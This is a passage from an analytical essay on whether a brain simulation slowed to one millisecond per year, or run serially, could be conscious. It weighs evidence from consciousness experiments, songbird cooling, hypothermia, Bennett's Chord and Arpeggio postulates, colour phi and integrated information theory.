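The supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised in the gamma range for as long as the picture was in view, but this did not happen. Areas that respond to faces or objects did synchronise with early visual areas, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at 2 to 25 hertz, and mostly because both were reacting to the picture appearing. People presumably went on seeing it for the full 1.5 seconds, which suggests that an experience can outlast any measurable synchrony between these areas.

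That evidence isn't conclusive, because only 12 of the electrodes inside the skull were in the early visual areas, and noise easily disturbs estimates of phase. The consortium also measured whether the strength of two signals rises and falls together. This showed brief gamma-range links between object areas and early visual areas, and between the prefrontal cortex and both face and object areas at about the time workspace theory predicts. But signals can strengthen and weaken together without their individual cycles lining up, so this is better evidence that the areas work together than that their activity is synchronised to the millisecond.

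Workspace theory did badly on a different prediction. Its supporters expected the prefrontal cortex to ignite when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because the person then starts to experience a blank screen. Between the two ignitions, they expected the brain to store the picture without sustained activity. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted responses to both its appearance and its disappearance. The analysis was probably sensitive enough to detect this pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas.

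The consortium did not declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and adds that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for similar tests in monkeys and mice.

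The missing ignition affects the case for consciousness in the slowed simulation as well as the case against it. A simulation can ignite at any S if all its parts slow equally. But if people's experience can change without a new ignition, consciousness may not consist in ignition, and the survival of ignition under slowing would then matter less. Workspace theory faces this problem at S = 1 too, so the problem gives no reason to think that slowing makes a simulation less likely to be conscious.

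### Half a second of unconscious processing

A single conscious perception can combine events that are much further apart in time than one gamma cycle. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines further and further out, which look like two streams moving apart. The lower half of the first line was shifted slightly to the left or right. The later lines make the first one invisible, but viewers still see its shift in the moving lines. If a later line is shifted the opposite way, the two shifts cancel out.

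When the shifts were 290 milliseconds apart, no viewer could report the first one separately, even after the researchers explained the display and told them to try. At 450 milliseconds, about half could. Whether the shifts combined also depended on when they occurred. Two shifts 330 milliseconds apart combined, but two only 160 milliseconds apart stayed separate if one came before the 450-millisecond mark and the other after it. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the brain unconsciously processes visual information over a window of up to 450 milliseconds, and that the viewer becomes aware of the combined result when the window closes.

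*Invisibility and interpretation*, an earlier paper from the same line of research, used magnetic stimulation to argue that consciousness of such a display doesn't emerge before 420 milliseconds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the decisive event happens by 130 milliseconds, as in Melloni's experiment, unless early synchrony is only a step towards consciousness.

If this account is right, the information behind an experience needn't all reach the brain at the same time. In the computer model that Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues built to explain their results, a "memory box" holds each shift until the window closes, much as a serial simulation holds one neuron's state while it computes the others. But the real storage takes place in a brain with a vast number of neurons active at once, so the results don't show that experience could arise if the neurons were active one at a time.

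The window doesn't seem to last a fixed number of milliseconds, which counts against reading it as a speed limit, even though sights too far apart in time don't combine. Its length varies from person to person and, according to *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, depends on how much processing the brain has to do. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that other objects appearing during the display don't close the window early. If the amount of processing sets the length, a brain that processes everything S times more slowly should have a window S times as long. At one simulated millisecond per year, that is up to 450 years.

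### Cooling a songbird's brain

Biologists can slow living neurons by cooling them. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, used this method to investigate which part of a songbird's brain sets the tempo of its song. They cooled an area called HVC and the area it sends signals to, RA. Cooling RA had no effect on the timing. Cooling HVC slowed the song by up to 45 per cent, stretching short and long features alike while hardly changing the sounds themselves.

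The song shows that a living circuit can go through the same sequence at a lower speed and still function. But cooling directly slowed only HVC, and the warm parts of the brain followed its slower signals. If the whole bird had slowed, its vocal organ would have vibrated more slowly too, and the song would have dropped in pitch. *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs* reproduces the effect of cooling in a simulation by lowering the rate constant for HVC, so that its signals to RA last twice as long.

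The stretching also has limits. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports a similar experiment with seven canaries. Their syllables grew longer as HVC cooled by up to 5 °C, but many broke into shorter pieces with further cooling. Apparently, a cold area and a warm one can stay coordinated only while their speeds are fairly close, much as ignition fails in a model if only some time constants change.

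Smaller changes of speed happen naturally. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo during a Mating Behavior*, found that a male finch's brain warms up when he meets a female, which largely explains why he then sings faster. His song tempo also varies over the day with his brain temperature. It seems unlikely that he is less conscious when he sings more slowly, although nobody has measured this. S stays below 2 in all these experiments, so they provide little evidence about an S of 32 billion.

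### Why people lose consciousness in the cold

Human hypothermia looks like stronger evidence against the argument for equal slowing. As body temperature falls from 37 °C to about 32 °C, people usually become clumsy, drowsy and confused. Most lose consciousness at around 30 °C or a few degrees below. At roughly 20 °C, the EEG is usually almost flat. If cold did nothing but slow the brain, this would be evidence that even slight slowing can end consciousness.

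The cold does much more than that, because it slows different processes by different amounts. Biologists describe the sensitivity of a process by its Q₁₀, the factor by which its rate changes over 10 °C. Cooling by Δ*T* degrees slows a process by

*S* = Q₁₀^(Δ*T*/10)

The molecular gates that let charged particles into and out of a neuron have a Q₁₀ of about 3, while the flow of particles through an open gate has a Q₁₀ nearer 1.4. Cooling from 37 °C to 30 °C therefore slows the gates by a factor of about 2.2 but the flow by only about 1.3. The balance between currents shifts, spikes change shape, and the connections between neurons become less reliable. Below a certain temperature, many neurons stop signalling. Hypothermia also weakens the heartbeat and reduces the brain's blood supply.

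If cold slowed every process in the brain equally, the brain's rhythms would stretch but continue, so a flat EEG is a sign that the system has broken down and not only slowed. Hypothermia confirms that a brain can't tolerate much uneven slowing. It neither supports nor rules out a minimum speed for consciousness, because cold never slows a human brain evenly enough to show the effect of slowness alone.

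### Why equal slowing is so hard to test

Nobody has compared a normal brain with a uniformly slowed one. Masks and shifted lines change when one signal arrives relative to another, while sleep, sedation and brain injury change how neurons affect each other. A uniformly slowed simulation would preserve both the relative timing of signals and the way neurons affect each other.

Suppose a future laboratory ran the Cogitate tests on an accurate brain simulation at S = 1 and again at S = 1,000. The simulated volunteer would give the same answers both times, because every part of the simulation would slow equally. The patterns of synchrony would also match in simulated time, so the results would not show whether slowing had removed the volunteer's experience.

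If the slowed volunteer's testimony is in doubt, a brain measure such as the complexity index can't establish whether the volunteer is conscious either, because researchers trust the index on the grounds that it agrees with what people say about whether they were conscious.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the position clearer. Let *R* be the hypothesis that consciousness needs the right relative timing, and *M* the hypothesis that it also needs a minimum speed by the clock. Then

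*P*(*R* | data) / *P*(*M* | data) = [*P*(data | *R*) / *P*(data | *M*)] × [*P*(*R*) / *P*(*M*)]

As with the evidence on ignition, both hypotheses predict nearly the same results at normal speed, so the fraction in square brackets is close to 1. The experiments therefore give people who already favoured either hypothesis little reason to change their minds.

Smaller experiments could still shift the odds a little. If mild cooling slowed a person's neurons by about 10 per cent, researchers could check whether a 450-millisecond integration window grew to about 495 milliseconds. If it did, the window would be lengthening as the neurons slowed, as *R* suggests. If it stayed at 450, something in the brain would be keeping its duration fixed, which would be the first real hint in favour of *M*. Even then, the result would concern an S of about 1.1, and having any experience at all might not require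 a window for combining sights.

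## Must all the parts of an experience exist at the same instant?

If you watch a red ball roll to the left, its colour, shape and movement seem to reach you together. Different groups of neurons respond to each, and in a living brain those groups can be active at the same time, whereas a computer that updates one neuron after another never has two active together. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (Bennett, 2026) argues that such a computer may therefore lack the experience even if it behaves exactly as the brain does. Bennett calls this problem the Temporal Gap. He first raised it in his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), and the later paper puts it in mathematical form.

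Bennett's argument is about serial updating, although the paper's title seems to rule out any mind that takes centuries to think. A system can be extremely slow without being serial, so the argument doesn't apply to all slow systems.

### Ingredients and windows

Bennett treats an experience as a list of ingredients that must all be true. An ingredient is a yes-or-no fact about a system's physical state, such as whether a certain neuron's voltage is above a threshold. He represents each ingredient by the set of states in which it is true, so the whole list is true in the states that belong to every set. He also proves that one can translate a high-level description, such as "seeing a red ball", into low-level ingredients that are true in exactly the same states. The proof is less significant than it sounds, because he already defines high-level descriptions using sets of low-level states.

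An experienced moment seems to last a short while, a stretch that philosophers call the specious present. Bennett therefore looks at windows of several consecutive states, and distinguishes two ways in which a list of ingredients can be true in a window:

Occurrence: for every ingredient, there is a time in the window at which it is true.

Co-instantiation: there is a time in the window at which every ingredient is true.

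The two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "there is", but one can be true while the other is false. For example, two housemates can each be at home at some point on Tuesday without ever being there at the same time.

The proof uses a system with three possible states, *a*, *b* and *c*, and two ingredients, *p* and *q*.

| State | Is *p* true? | Is *q* true? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | No |
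| *b* | No | Yes |
| *c* | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the system goes from *a* to *b*. Over that two-state window, *p* and *q* each occur, but they are never true together. The two ingredients are compatible, since both are true in state *c*, but the system doesn't pass through *c*. Co-instantiation therefore guarantees occurrence, but occurrence doesn't guarantee co-instantiation if there are at least two ingredients and the window has at least two states.

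Nobody should dispute this. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) describes it as a standard fact of modal logic. Its relevance to consciousness is controversial.

### Chord and Arpeggio

Bennett proposes two postulates about whether all the parts of an experience must exist at the same instant. He first called them StrongSync and WeakSync, then renamed them Chord and Arpeggio, after notes played together and notes played in turn.

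- **StrongSync, or Chord:** a system experiences a moment only if all the moment's ingredients are true together at some instant within its window.
- **WeakSync, or Arpeggio:** each ingredient must occur somewhere in the window, but a system can experience some moments whose ingredients never all coincide.

Chord and Arpeggio can't both be true, because the second half of Arpeggio contradicts Chord. Both are only about what experience needs, so a system could satisfy Chord and still feel nothing.

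Bennett makes clear that the theorem gives no reason to prefer either postulate. He adopts Chord as a "default working hypothesis" because of evidence from the brain: the synchrony that accompanies seeing a masked word, the failure of activity to spread in deep sleep, and the complexity index. He admits that these findings don't prove Chord.

These findings support Chord less than he suggests, because phase synchrony doesn't require simultaneous peaks and the other two findings are about causal influence. In all these experiments, the unconscious brains also had vast numbers of neurons active in parallel, just as the conscious ones did. None of the experiments compared a brain that satisfied Chord with one that satisfied only Arpeggio.

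Bennett suggests testing the postulates by building two machines that behave identically, one parallel and one serial, and measuring how their ingredients coincide. Under Chord, only the parallel machine could have experiences that need many ingredients at once. But the machines would give identical reports, so the researchers could not tell which one was conscious. The same problem arises with a simulation run at two speeds.

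### Why a strictly serial machine fails

Bennett connects Chord with hardware by defining a machine's concurrency capacity, *c*, as the largest number of contributors that can be active at the same time. Suppose an experience needs *n* contributors to be active together. If *c* is less than *n*, at least one of them is inactive at every instant, so the ingredients are never all present at once. A longer window doesn't help, because it just adds instants at which something is missing.

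A strictly serial machine has a capacity of 1, so under Chord it can't have any experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors. It can still satisfy the occurrence condition by activating those contributors in turn. A processor that cycles through 86 billion neurons can activate every neuron within a window of 86 billion updates, but it can never have two active at once, however long the window is.

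Real machines can fall in between. Ye's chip updates 42 fruit-fly neurons at once, so its capacity is 42 if a neuron counts as active only while it is being updated.

This sharp threshold is awkward for Chord. Suppose a machine has a separate processor for every neuron, and we remove the processors one by one and let the rest share the work. If seeing the ball needs a million neurons active at once, the machine could see it with a million processors but not with 999,999, although it would go on describing the ball in the same words. A defender of Chord could answer that simpler experiences need fewer contributors, so the machine's experience would shrink gradually. But then at some stage the machine would have only scraps of experience while sincerely describing a full scene. Anyone who finds Joe, Chalmers's spectator who sees faint pink and calls it bright red, hard to believe should find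 this machine hard to believe too.

### A slow parallel brain and a fast serial one

Time in the theorem is Bennett's "objective time", which counts changes of state rather than seconds, so if nothing changes there is no next moment. He also proves that a single tick of the high-level description can cover any number of low-level changes. A mind whose moments each took centuries would therefore be consistent with his mathematics.

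Suppose every current and pulse in the artificial brain moves 32 billion times more slowly. If its neurons for colour, shape and movement would all have been active together for 10 milliseconds at S = 1, they are now active together for ten years. Uniform slowing can't stop their activity from overlapping. This is true whether or not the window stretches too, because co-instantiation needs only one instant, and any window within those ten years contains many.

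A fast enough serial processor could simulate a whole brain in real time. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it would have to perform about 860 trillion neuron updates per second. The simulation would answer questions as quickly as a person does, but it would still violate Chord, even if the processor were a thousand times faster.

Thought experiments about minds run by hand also divide in this way. Block's own version of the Chinese nation fails because its citizens act one at a time, but the common retelling, in which each citizen plays one neuron, may pass. The book of Einstein's brain fails, however fast it is read, because it has only one reader.

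### Do values in a computer's memory count?

*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) repeats a result from the first paper that is the best defence of serial machines. If every ingredient, once true, stays true until the window ends, then occurrence is enough for co-instantiation, because all the other ingredients are still true when the last one becomes true. Similarly, if none of the housemates goes out again after coming home, they are all in when the last one arrives.

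Computer memory keeps values in this way. A single processor that simulates one millisecond per year takes about 37 days to update every neuron once, which advances the simulated brain by 0.1 milliseconds. A voltage computed on the first day is still in memory on the last, so when the processor finishes, the memory contains the brain's complete state for that step. If the program keeps these values in one block of memory while writing the next set into another, the complete state lasts throughout the following 37 days.

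So if "this neuron is at −50 millivolts" is true whenever the memory contains that value, a strictly serial machine can meet Chord's requirement of co-instantiation. The capacity theorem avoids this result only because its ingredients are statements like "this contributor is active now", which stop being true when the processor moves on. The theorem is correct, but it rules out a serial brain simulation only if experience depends on what is active rather than on what is present in memory.

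Perrier and Bennett discuss a similar distinction in AI agents that combine a language model with a separate memory. Such an agent might store a privacy rule in memory but fail to retrieve it before acting. They count an ingredient as active only if it can affect the model's next run, so the stored rule isn't active until the agent retrieves it into the prompt.

It isn't obvious how to apply this to a simulated neuron. If the "next inference" corresponds to the processor's next operation, almost none of the stored voltages are active, because the processor reads only a few numbers at a time. If it corresponds to the next step of simulated time, they are all active, because each helps determine the brain's next state. The second comparison seems fairer, because Perrier and Bennett treat a whole run of a language model as a single step, even though it also takes a computer many operations,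 many of them in sequence. However, they are measuring whether an agent acts on its stated identity, so they needn't accept the same standard for consciousness.

A defender of Chord might reply that a stored number does nothing, whereas a living neuron's voltage is always acting on the channels in its membrane. The difference is real but smaller than it seems. In one common kind of memory, two tiny circuits store each bit by continually keeping each other in their current states, so storing a value is itself a physical activity. Bennett concedes that real machines are not perfectly sequential at the physical level, and that the practical question is which scale of concurrency matters.

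The defender could still object that the circuits storing one neuron's voltage don't act on the circuits storing another's. That is true until the processor reads them. But the objection concerns the hardware's causal structure, which is the subject of integrated information theory, and it would apply even if every stored value were present at the same instant.

### Does a living brain have such an instant?

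Whether a brain satisfies Chord also depends on the choice of ingredients. A neuron that fires 50 times a second is in the middle of a spike only about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose an experience needed 100 such neurons, firing independently, to be in mid-spike together. The chance of this at any given instant would be

0.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³⁰

Real neurons don't fire independently, and synchrony makes simultaneous spikes much more likely. But neurons in a steady phase relation can still fire several milliseconds apart, which is longer than a spike lasts. So if the parts of an experience are spikes, they may well not all exist at the same instant in a brain either.

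Bennett chooses longer-lasting ingredients, including patterns of firing, voltages and temporary states of synapses, and estimates that a state of the cortex typically persists for 10 to 100 milliseconds. A brain plausibly has instants at which all these ingredients are true. However, some of them are hard to describe as facts about an instant. You can't tell a neuron's firing rate from a single moment, any more than you can tell a song's tempo from one. And if an ingredient can persist in a brain between spikes, a defender of Chord needs to explain why it can't persist in a computer between updates.

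Signals inside the brain are also slow. Bennett reanalyses estimates for 15 primates of how long signals take to cross the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The crossing took more than 25 milliseconds through fibres of median thickness in four of the animals, and more than five milliseconds even through the fast fibres in ten of them. The heaviest brain weighed 148 times as much as the lightest, while the crossing times varied by a factor of a little over three.

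At any instant, each half of the brain is responding to what the other half was doing several milliseconds earlier. A snapshot would show all the ingredients of the experience but not their effects on one another, which take time.

Relativity raises a further problem, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Take two events that are simultaneous in a brain's own frame of reference and a distance *L* apart. For an observer moving at speed *u* along the line between them, they are separated by

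Δ*t* = γ*uL*/*c*²

where γ is the same factor as for the traveller on the spaceship. For a brain 15 centimetres across and an observer at walking pace, the disagreement is a few billionths of a billionth of a second. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it is still only about a nanosecond.

For ingredients that last for milliseconds, this makes no practical difference. If they all overlap for more than half a nanosecond, the time light takes to cross the brain, every such observer will agree that they are all true at some instant. Uniform slowing lengthens the overlap, so a slowed brain meets this condition by a wider margin.

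Making consciousness depend on an exact instant is still odd. Two very brief events that are far apart can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another, and both observers can be right. Both would agree about whether a signal from one event could have reached the other. Partly for this reason, Gómez-Emilsson argues in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust* that the unity of experience should rest on features that every observer agrees on, such as the topology of a field, rather than on synchrony. In *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, Sendall (2025) also uses a condition that doesn't depend on the observer, requiring that causal influence be able to cross the system within a certain window of proper time.

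### How large can a conscious moment be?

Bennett came to think that simultaneity isn't enough. Two distant neurons could be in the right states at the same instant by coincidence, and he asks why that should matter if they don't interact. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Chord therefore also requires the places in the system that carry the ingredients to exchange signals in both directions within the window. Arpeggio doesn't require simultaneity or this exchange.

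The second requirement limits the size of a conscious system. Let θ be the length of the window, *v* the top speed of signals and *D* the distance between the two sites that are furthest apart. If a round trip between two linked sites fits into θ, then at least one direction takes no more than θ/2, so the sites are at most *v*θ/2 apart. If it takes at most *h* links to get from any site to any other, the whole system can be no larger than *h* times that distance:

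*D* ≤ κ*v*θ, where κ = *h*/2

κ is 1 if all the sites communicate through a central hub, which puts the furthest sites two links apart, and ½ if every site must communicate directly with every other. With a window of 20 milliseconds and signals that travel at 10 metres per second, the size limit is 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 centimetres with direct links. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so on these figures it could be a single conscious system only with a hub. With a window of 50 milliseconds, which Bennett uses elsewhere, the limits rise to 50 and 25 centimetres, and the brain is smaller than both.

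Bennett's conclusion that "A mind can only get so big" follows from the formula only if the arrangement of links is fixed. In a chain of 1,001 sites, each exchanging signals only with its neighbours, the ends are 1,000 links apart, so κ is 500. With a 20-millisecond window, the chain could be 100 metres long, and a signal would need at least 10 seconds to travel from one end to the other, 500 times the length of the window. Requiring round trips only between neighbours therefore doesn't ensure that a whole moment holds together within its window.

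Unlike the earlier theorem, this formula includes a time in seconds, so it could in principle exclude slow minds. Slowing a brain to one millisecond of activity per year reduces *v* by a factor of 32 billion. If the window stayed at 50 milliseconds, the largest possible conscious system would be smaller than an atom.

The window need not stay the same, however. Bennett insists that θ is not a constant of nature, and that the processes which combine the ingredients determine its length. It must be long enough for the exchange of signals. If the ingredients coincide only because they persist, it must also be no longer than τ, the time for which the shortest-lived of them lasts:

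*D*/(κ*v*) ≤ θ ≤ τ

For a human brain with a hub, his figures allow any window between 15 and 50 milliseconds. Uniform slowing multiplies both limits by the slowing factor S, so at one simulated millisecond per year they become 15 and 50 years. The window stretches by the same factor, so it still falls between the limits.

Bennett's discussion of ant colonies confirms that he doesn't object to slowness alone. Signals cross a colony at about a centimetre per second, so they take about 1,000 seconds to cover 10 metres, which is much too slow if the ingredients last for milliseconds. But colony-wide patterns, such as scent trails, can last for hours, and the formula then allows a colony up to about 100 metres across. He still doubts that a colony is conscious, because these patterns may not be facts about a single instant and the ants may not all contribute at once.

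Signals cross a data centre quickly enough that an AI system's size is no obstacle, but the hardware updates only some of the system's values at any moment. Bennett concludes that under Chord this could prevent a unified experience. His reasoning applies equally to the single processor that simulates a brain, and it again assumes that values stored in memory don't count towards the experience while they aren't being updated.

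Simultaneity and mutual influence are separate requirements, and a system can meet either without the other.

| | The parts affect one another | The parts do not affect one another |
|---|---|---|
| Active together | Living brain; uniformly slowed artificial brain | Scattered brain whose neurons a timetable sets off together |
| Active one at a time | Serial simulation | Scattered brain whose neurons a timetable sets off in turn |

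Bennett mostly argues for the top left of this table by attacking Arpeggio, which allows all four cases. He points out that over a long enough window almost anything could satisfy Arpeggio, including a river or an old rock. But Arpeggio is only a necessary condition for consciousness, so satisfying it doesn't make a rock conscious. His own theory also requires a conscious system to distinguish what it does from what merely happens, which a rock can't do.

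Someone who shares his worry about rocks could therefore require mutual influence but not simultaneity. This would exclude the two scattered brains but not the serial simulation, as long as influence through a shared memory counts. The evidence from sleep and the complexity index fits this position at least as well as it fits Chord.

### A spot that seems to change colour

Long before Bennett's papers, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the Observer*, argued that it is a mistake to look for the instant at which an experience comes together. Descartes thought everything we perceive must pass through the pineal gland to reach the mind. Hardly anyone believes this now, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think many scientists still assume that the brain has a finish line, and that we become conscious of things in the order in which they cross it. They call this picture the Cartesian Theater.

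Different brain areas process an object's colour, shape and movement at different times, over up to several hundred milliseconds. Information about one event may reach one area before another, and nothing makes either arrival the moment when the event is experienced. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that there is no place in the brain where all this information comes together.

Their main example is an illusion called colour phi. A red spot flashes on a screen, and 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and abruptly turns green halfway. The brain had no information about the green spot until it flashed, so how could the moving spot seem to turn green on the way there?

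One explanation is that the brain delays the experience until it has added the movement. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Stalinesque", after show trials that present a false story from the start. The other is that people briefly experience two stationary spots and then misremember them, which they call "Orwellian", after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Reaction times can't settle which account is right. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people told to press a button when they see red would press just as soon whether or not a green spot followed, which suggests that they experience the red spot before the green one appears. But a supporter of the Stalinesque account can reply that the brain started the button press unconsciously. Both accounts fit everything people say and everything that happens in their brains. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact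 about which is right, and that any moment chosen as the start of consciousness would be arbitrary.

If you think there is always a definite fact about what someone is experiencing, you may reject that conclusion and say instead that one account is true but we can't find out which. Dennett and Kinsbourne also point out, independently of their conclusion, that the time at which the brain represents an event can differ from the time at which it represents the event as happening.

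They illustrate this with the British Empire in 1815, when British soldiers fought at New Orleans after a peace treaty had been signed in Belgium. In their version, news of the battle reaches a commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the treaty on day 40. The letters are dated, so he still knows that the treaty came first. Similarly, a brain could represent a ball's colour and movement as simultaneous without representing them at the same time. The feeling that a moment of experience is unified and simultaneous, which is Bennett's starting point, is therefore poor evidence for Chord.

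This doesn't refute Chord. Bennett doesn't need a finish line or an inner audience, since his ingredients can be spread across the brain. He also doesn't need to establish exactly when an experience begins, as long as its window includes one instant at which all the ingredients are present.

Colour phi could still be a problem for Bennett. He proposes to test Chord by looking for windows in which every ingredient occurs but they never all coincide, and checking whether people still show signs of a unified experience. The flashes in colour phi are 200 milliseconds apart, at least twice as long as he expects a cortical state to last. If the ingredients are the brain's first responses to red and to green, they may never be present together, yet people report one continuous event. Bennett could reply that the ingredients belong to the brain's later conclusion that a red spot moved and turned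 green, and that all parts of this conclusion can be present at once. But then the brain only has to keep its earlier results in some form until it can combine them, which a serial simulation also does.

In a simulation that runs at one millisecond per year, the green spot appears 200 years after the red one. The simulated person eventually reports a single spot that changed colour on the way, just as we do. Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that there is a fact about whether someone with an ordinary brain spends the fifth of a second between the spots experiencing a stationary red one, because nothing in the brain's workings, or in anything the person could say or remember, would settle the question. Their reasoning gives no support for treating the simulation's two centuries differently, even if so long a gap makes it seem that there must be a fact, because slowing every part equally adds nothing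 that would settle it.

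## What do theories based on physical structure say about a slow simulation?

The case for equal slowing is strongest if consciousness depends on computation. Integrated information theory, electromagnetic field theories and biological views instead tie consciousness to the physical system that does the computing, so they can have different implications for two machines that both take a year to get through a millisecond of brain activity. One is an ordinary computer running a simulation. The other is the slow artificial brain, a physical network with a separate part for every neuron, in which all currents and pulses move 32 billion times more slowly than in a living brain.

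| Theory | Slow simulation on an ordinary computer | Slow artificial brain | Does speed itself matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious at any speed | Conscious, if it keeps its causal structure | No |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Not conscious at any speed | Possibly conscious, if the material between the neurons slows too | Only if the field's absolute strength matters |
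| Biological views | Not conscious at any speed | Probably not conscious unless it is also alive | Perhaps, because living matter decays |

### How integrated information theory measures a system

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, starts from features that its supporters find in every experience, such as unity and definite limits. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains how the theory turns these features into requirements on physical systems. The basic requirement is cause-effect power, meaning that the system's present state must constrain its own past and future states.

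To measure this power, a researcher would put the system into each of its possible states and record how likely every next state is. The researcher would then look for the division into parts that least reduces the system's power over its own past and future when those parts stop affecting one another. The size of that reduction is the system's integrated information, φₛ. Suppose two units each copy the other's last state. If we cut the connections between them, neither unit's state helps predict what the pair will do next, so φₛ is above zero. If each unit copied only itself, the cut would change nothing and φₛ would be zero.

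Many overlapping groups of parts in a brain will have some integrated information. According to the theory, of these overlapping groups, only the one with the most, called a complex, is conscious. A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness the complex has by adding up what all its parts specify, separately and in combination.

### Which time step counts

A researcher could describe a brain in time steps of a microsecond, a millisecond or a minute, and φₛ would usually differ between these descriptions. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* lists all three as possible grains for neurons, and its rule is to use the grain with the highest φₛ.

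Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) argue in *Can the macro beat the micro?* that causal power can be stronger at a coarser grain than at the finest one, even though the finest grain leaves nothing out. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Intrinsic units*. Four noisy on-off units form two pairs, and a unit is very likely to switch on if both members of the other pair are on. Treated as four separate units, the whole system has a φₛ of 0.020, while each pair has 0.044. If we treat each pair as a single larger unit that is on only when both its members are, the system of two larger units has a φₛ of 1.004. Grouping the units removes much of the noise, so each state is a better guide to the next.

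Grouping can also extend over several updates. In another example, with eight units, the best score at the finest grain is 0.135. Grouping them into two larger units of four, with states defined over two updates, raises the score to 1.118.

Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's units are minicolumns (small columns of neighbouring neurons), the winning time step may be about 30 milliseconds. This is roughly the interval below which people perceive two sights or sounds as simultaneous. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, report an estimate of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Whatever the right figure is, the theory implies that only changes at the winning grain affect experience. If a neuron fires slightly earlier but its minicolumn still ends up in the same state, the person feels no difference.

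### Slowing a network moves its grain

These time steps are estimates for living brains, and the theory sets no limit on how long a step can be. Marshall and colleagues measure grain in updates rather than in units of time because the theory doesn't treat space and time as fundamental.

Let *T*(δ) be the table of transition probabilities for a time step of length δ. If every process in the network slows by a factor of S, the same transitions take S times as long:

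*T*_slow(Sδ) = *T*(δ)

Since φₛ depends only on these probabilities and the system's current state, it follows that

φ_slow(Sδ) = φ(δ)

A graph of φₛ against step length would therefore keep its shape and shift towards longer steps. If a brain's winning step is 30 milliseconds at S = 1, the slow artificial brain's would be 30 years, with the same φₛ and causal structure. According to the theory, the two brains would have the same experience.

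Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, checked part of this reasoning in a small model. They simulated two connected units that affected themselves and each other only after a delay of 10 steps, then calculated Φ for many step lengths. It peaked at exactly 10. When they let the delay vary randomly between 9 and 11 steps, the peak stayed at about 10. This suggests that a longer delay would move the peak to a longer step length, although they didn't try delays of very different lengths.

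Their results from real brains were less clear. Recordings from 13 fruit flies showed no peak in Φ at any intermediate step length. The ratio between Φ in waking and anaesthetised flies did peak, at about 5 milliseconds, but only with one of their two methods for setting the step length. So the evidence that Φ peaks at a particular time grain in real brains is still weak, and the argument about slowing rests mainly on the mathematics.

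In this theory, long silences would not by themselves rule out consciousness in the slow artificial brain. A neuron might go a thousand years between spikes, but it still contributes as long as it could fire, because its silence also constrains what happens next.

Noise could be a problem because the atoms in the slow artificial brain still vibrate at their usual rate. A 30-year step therefore contains 32 billion times as many atomic events as a 30-millisecond step. If a unit's state flips at random once in every billion atomic updates, the chance of a flip over 1,000 updates is about one in a million. Over 32 billion times as many updates, the unit would flip about 32,000 times, and its later state would not depend on its earlier one. The engineers would have to increase each part's stability by the same factor as the slowdown.

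The theory also restricts what can go inside a slow neuron. *Intrinsic units* requires a larger unit to have more integrated information (φₛ) than any smaller system within it, including systems that work in shorter steps. Engineers might build each slow neuron around a fast, tightly connected circuit that sits idle for most of the year. That circuit could have a higher φₛ than the whole neuron, in which case the neuron would not count as a unit. If the engineers avoid both problems, the material makes no difference. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

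### A computer that simulates four units

Ordinary computers do much worse. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a system of four connected on-off units with a basic 117-unit computer that simulates it perfectly. The computer's registers hold the states of the four simulated units, and its program contains the rules by which those states change. A selecting circuit combines the two to find the next states, and a clock then lets the registers change. Each simulated step takes eight updates of the computer.

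The four-unit system is a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer simulating it has a φₛ of zero as a whole and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When they replaced the four units with a system that followed a different rule, the new system had a very different causal structure, but the computer simulating it still consisted of simple fragments.

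Measured in updates, the computer runs eight times more slowly than the system it simulates. If eight updates are treated as one step, its registers pass through the same states as the original. But Marshall and colleagues found that coarser grains like this don't restore the missing structure, because the computer has bottlenecks that all influence must pass through. *Intrinsic units* gives a rule that helps explain this. Two larger units can't both use the same go-between to affect the rest of the system, because that would count the go-between's causal power twice. The computer's registers affect one another only through shared circuits.

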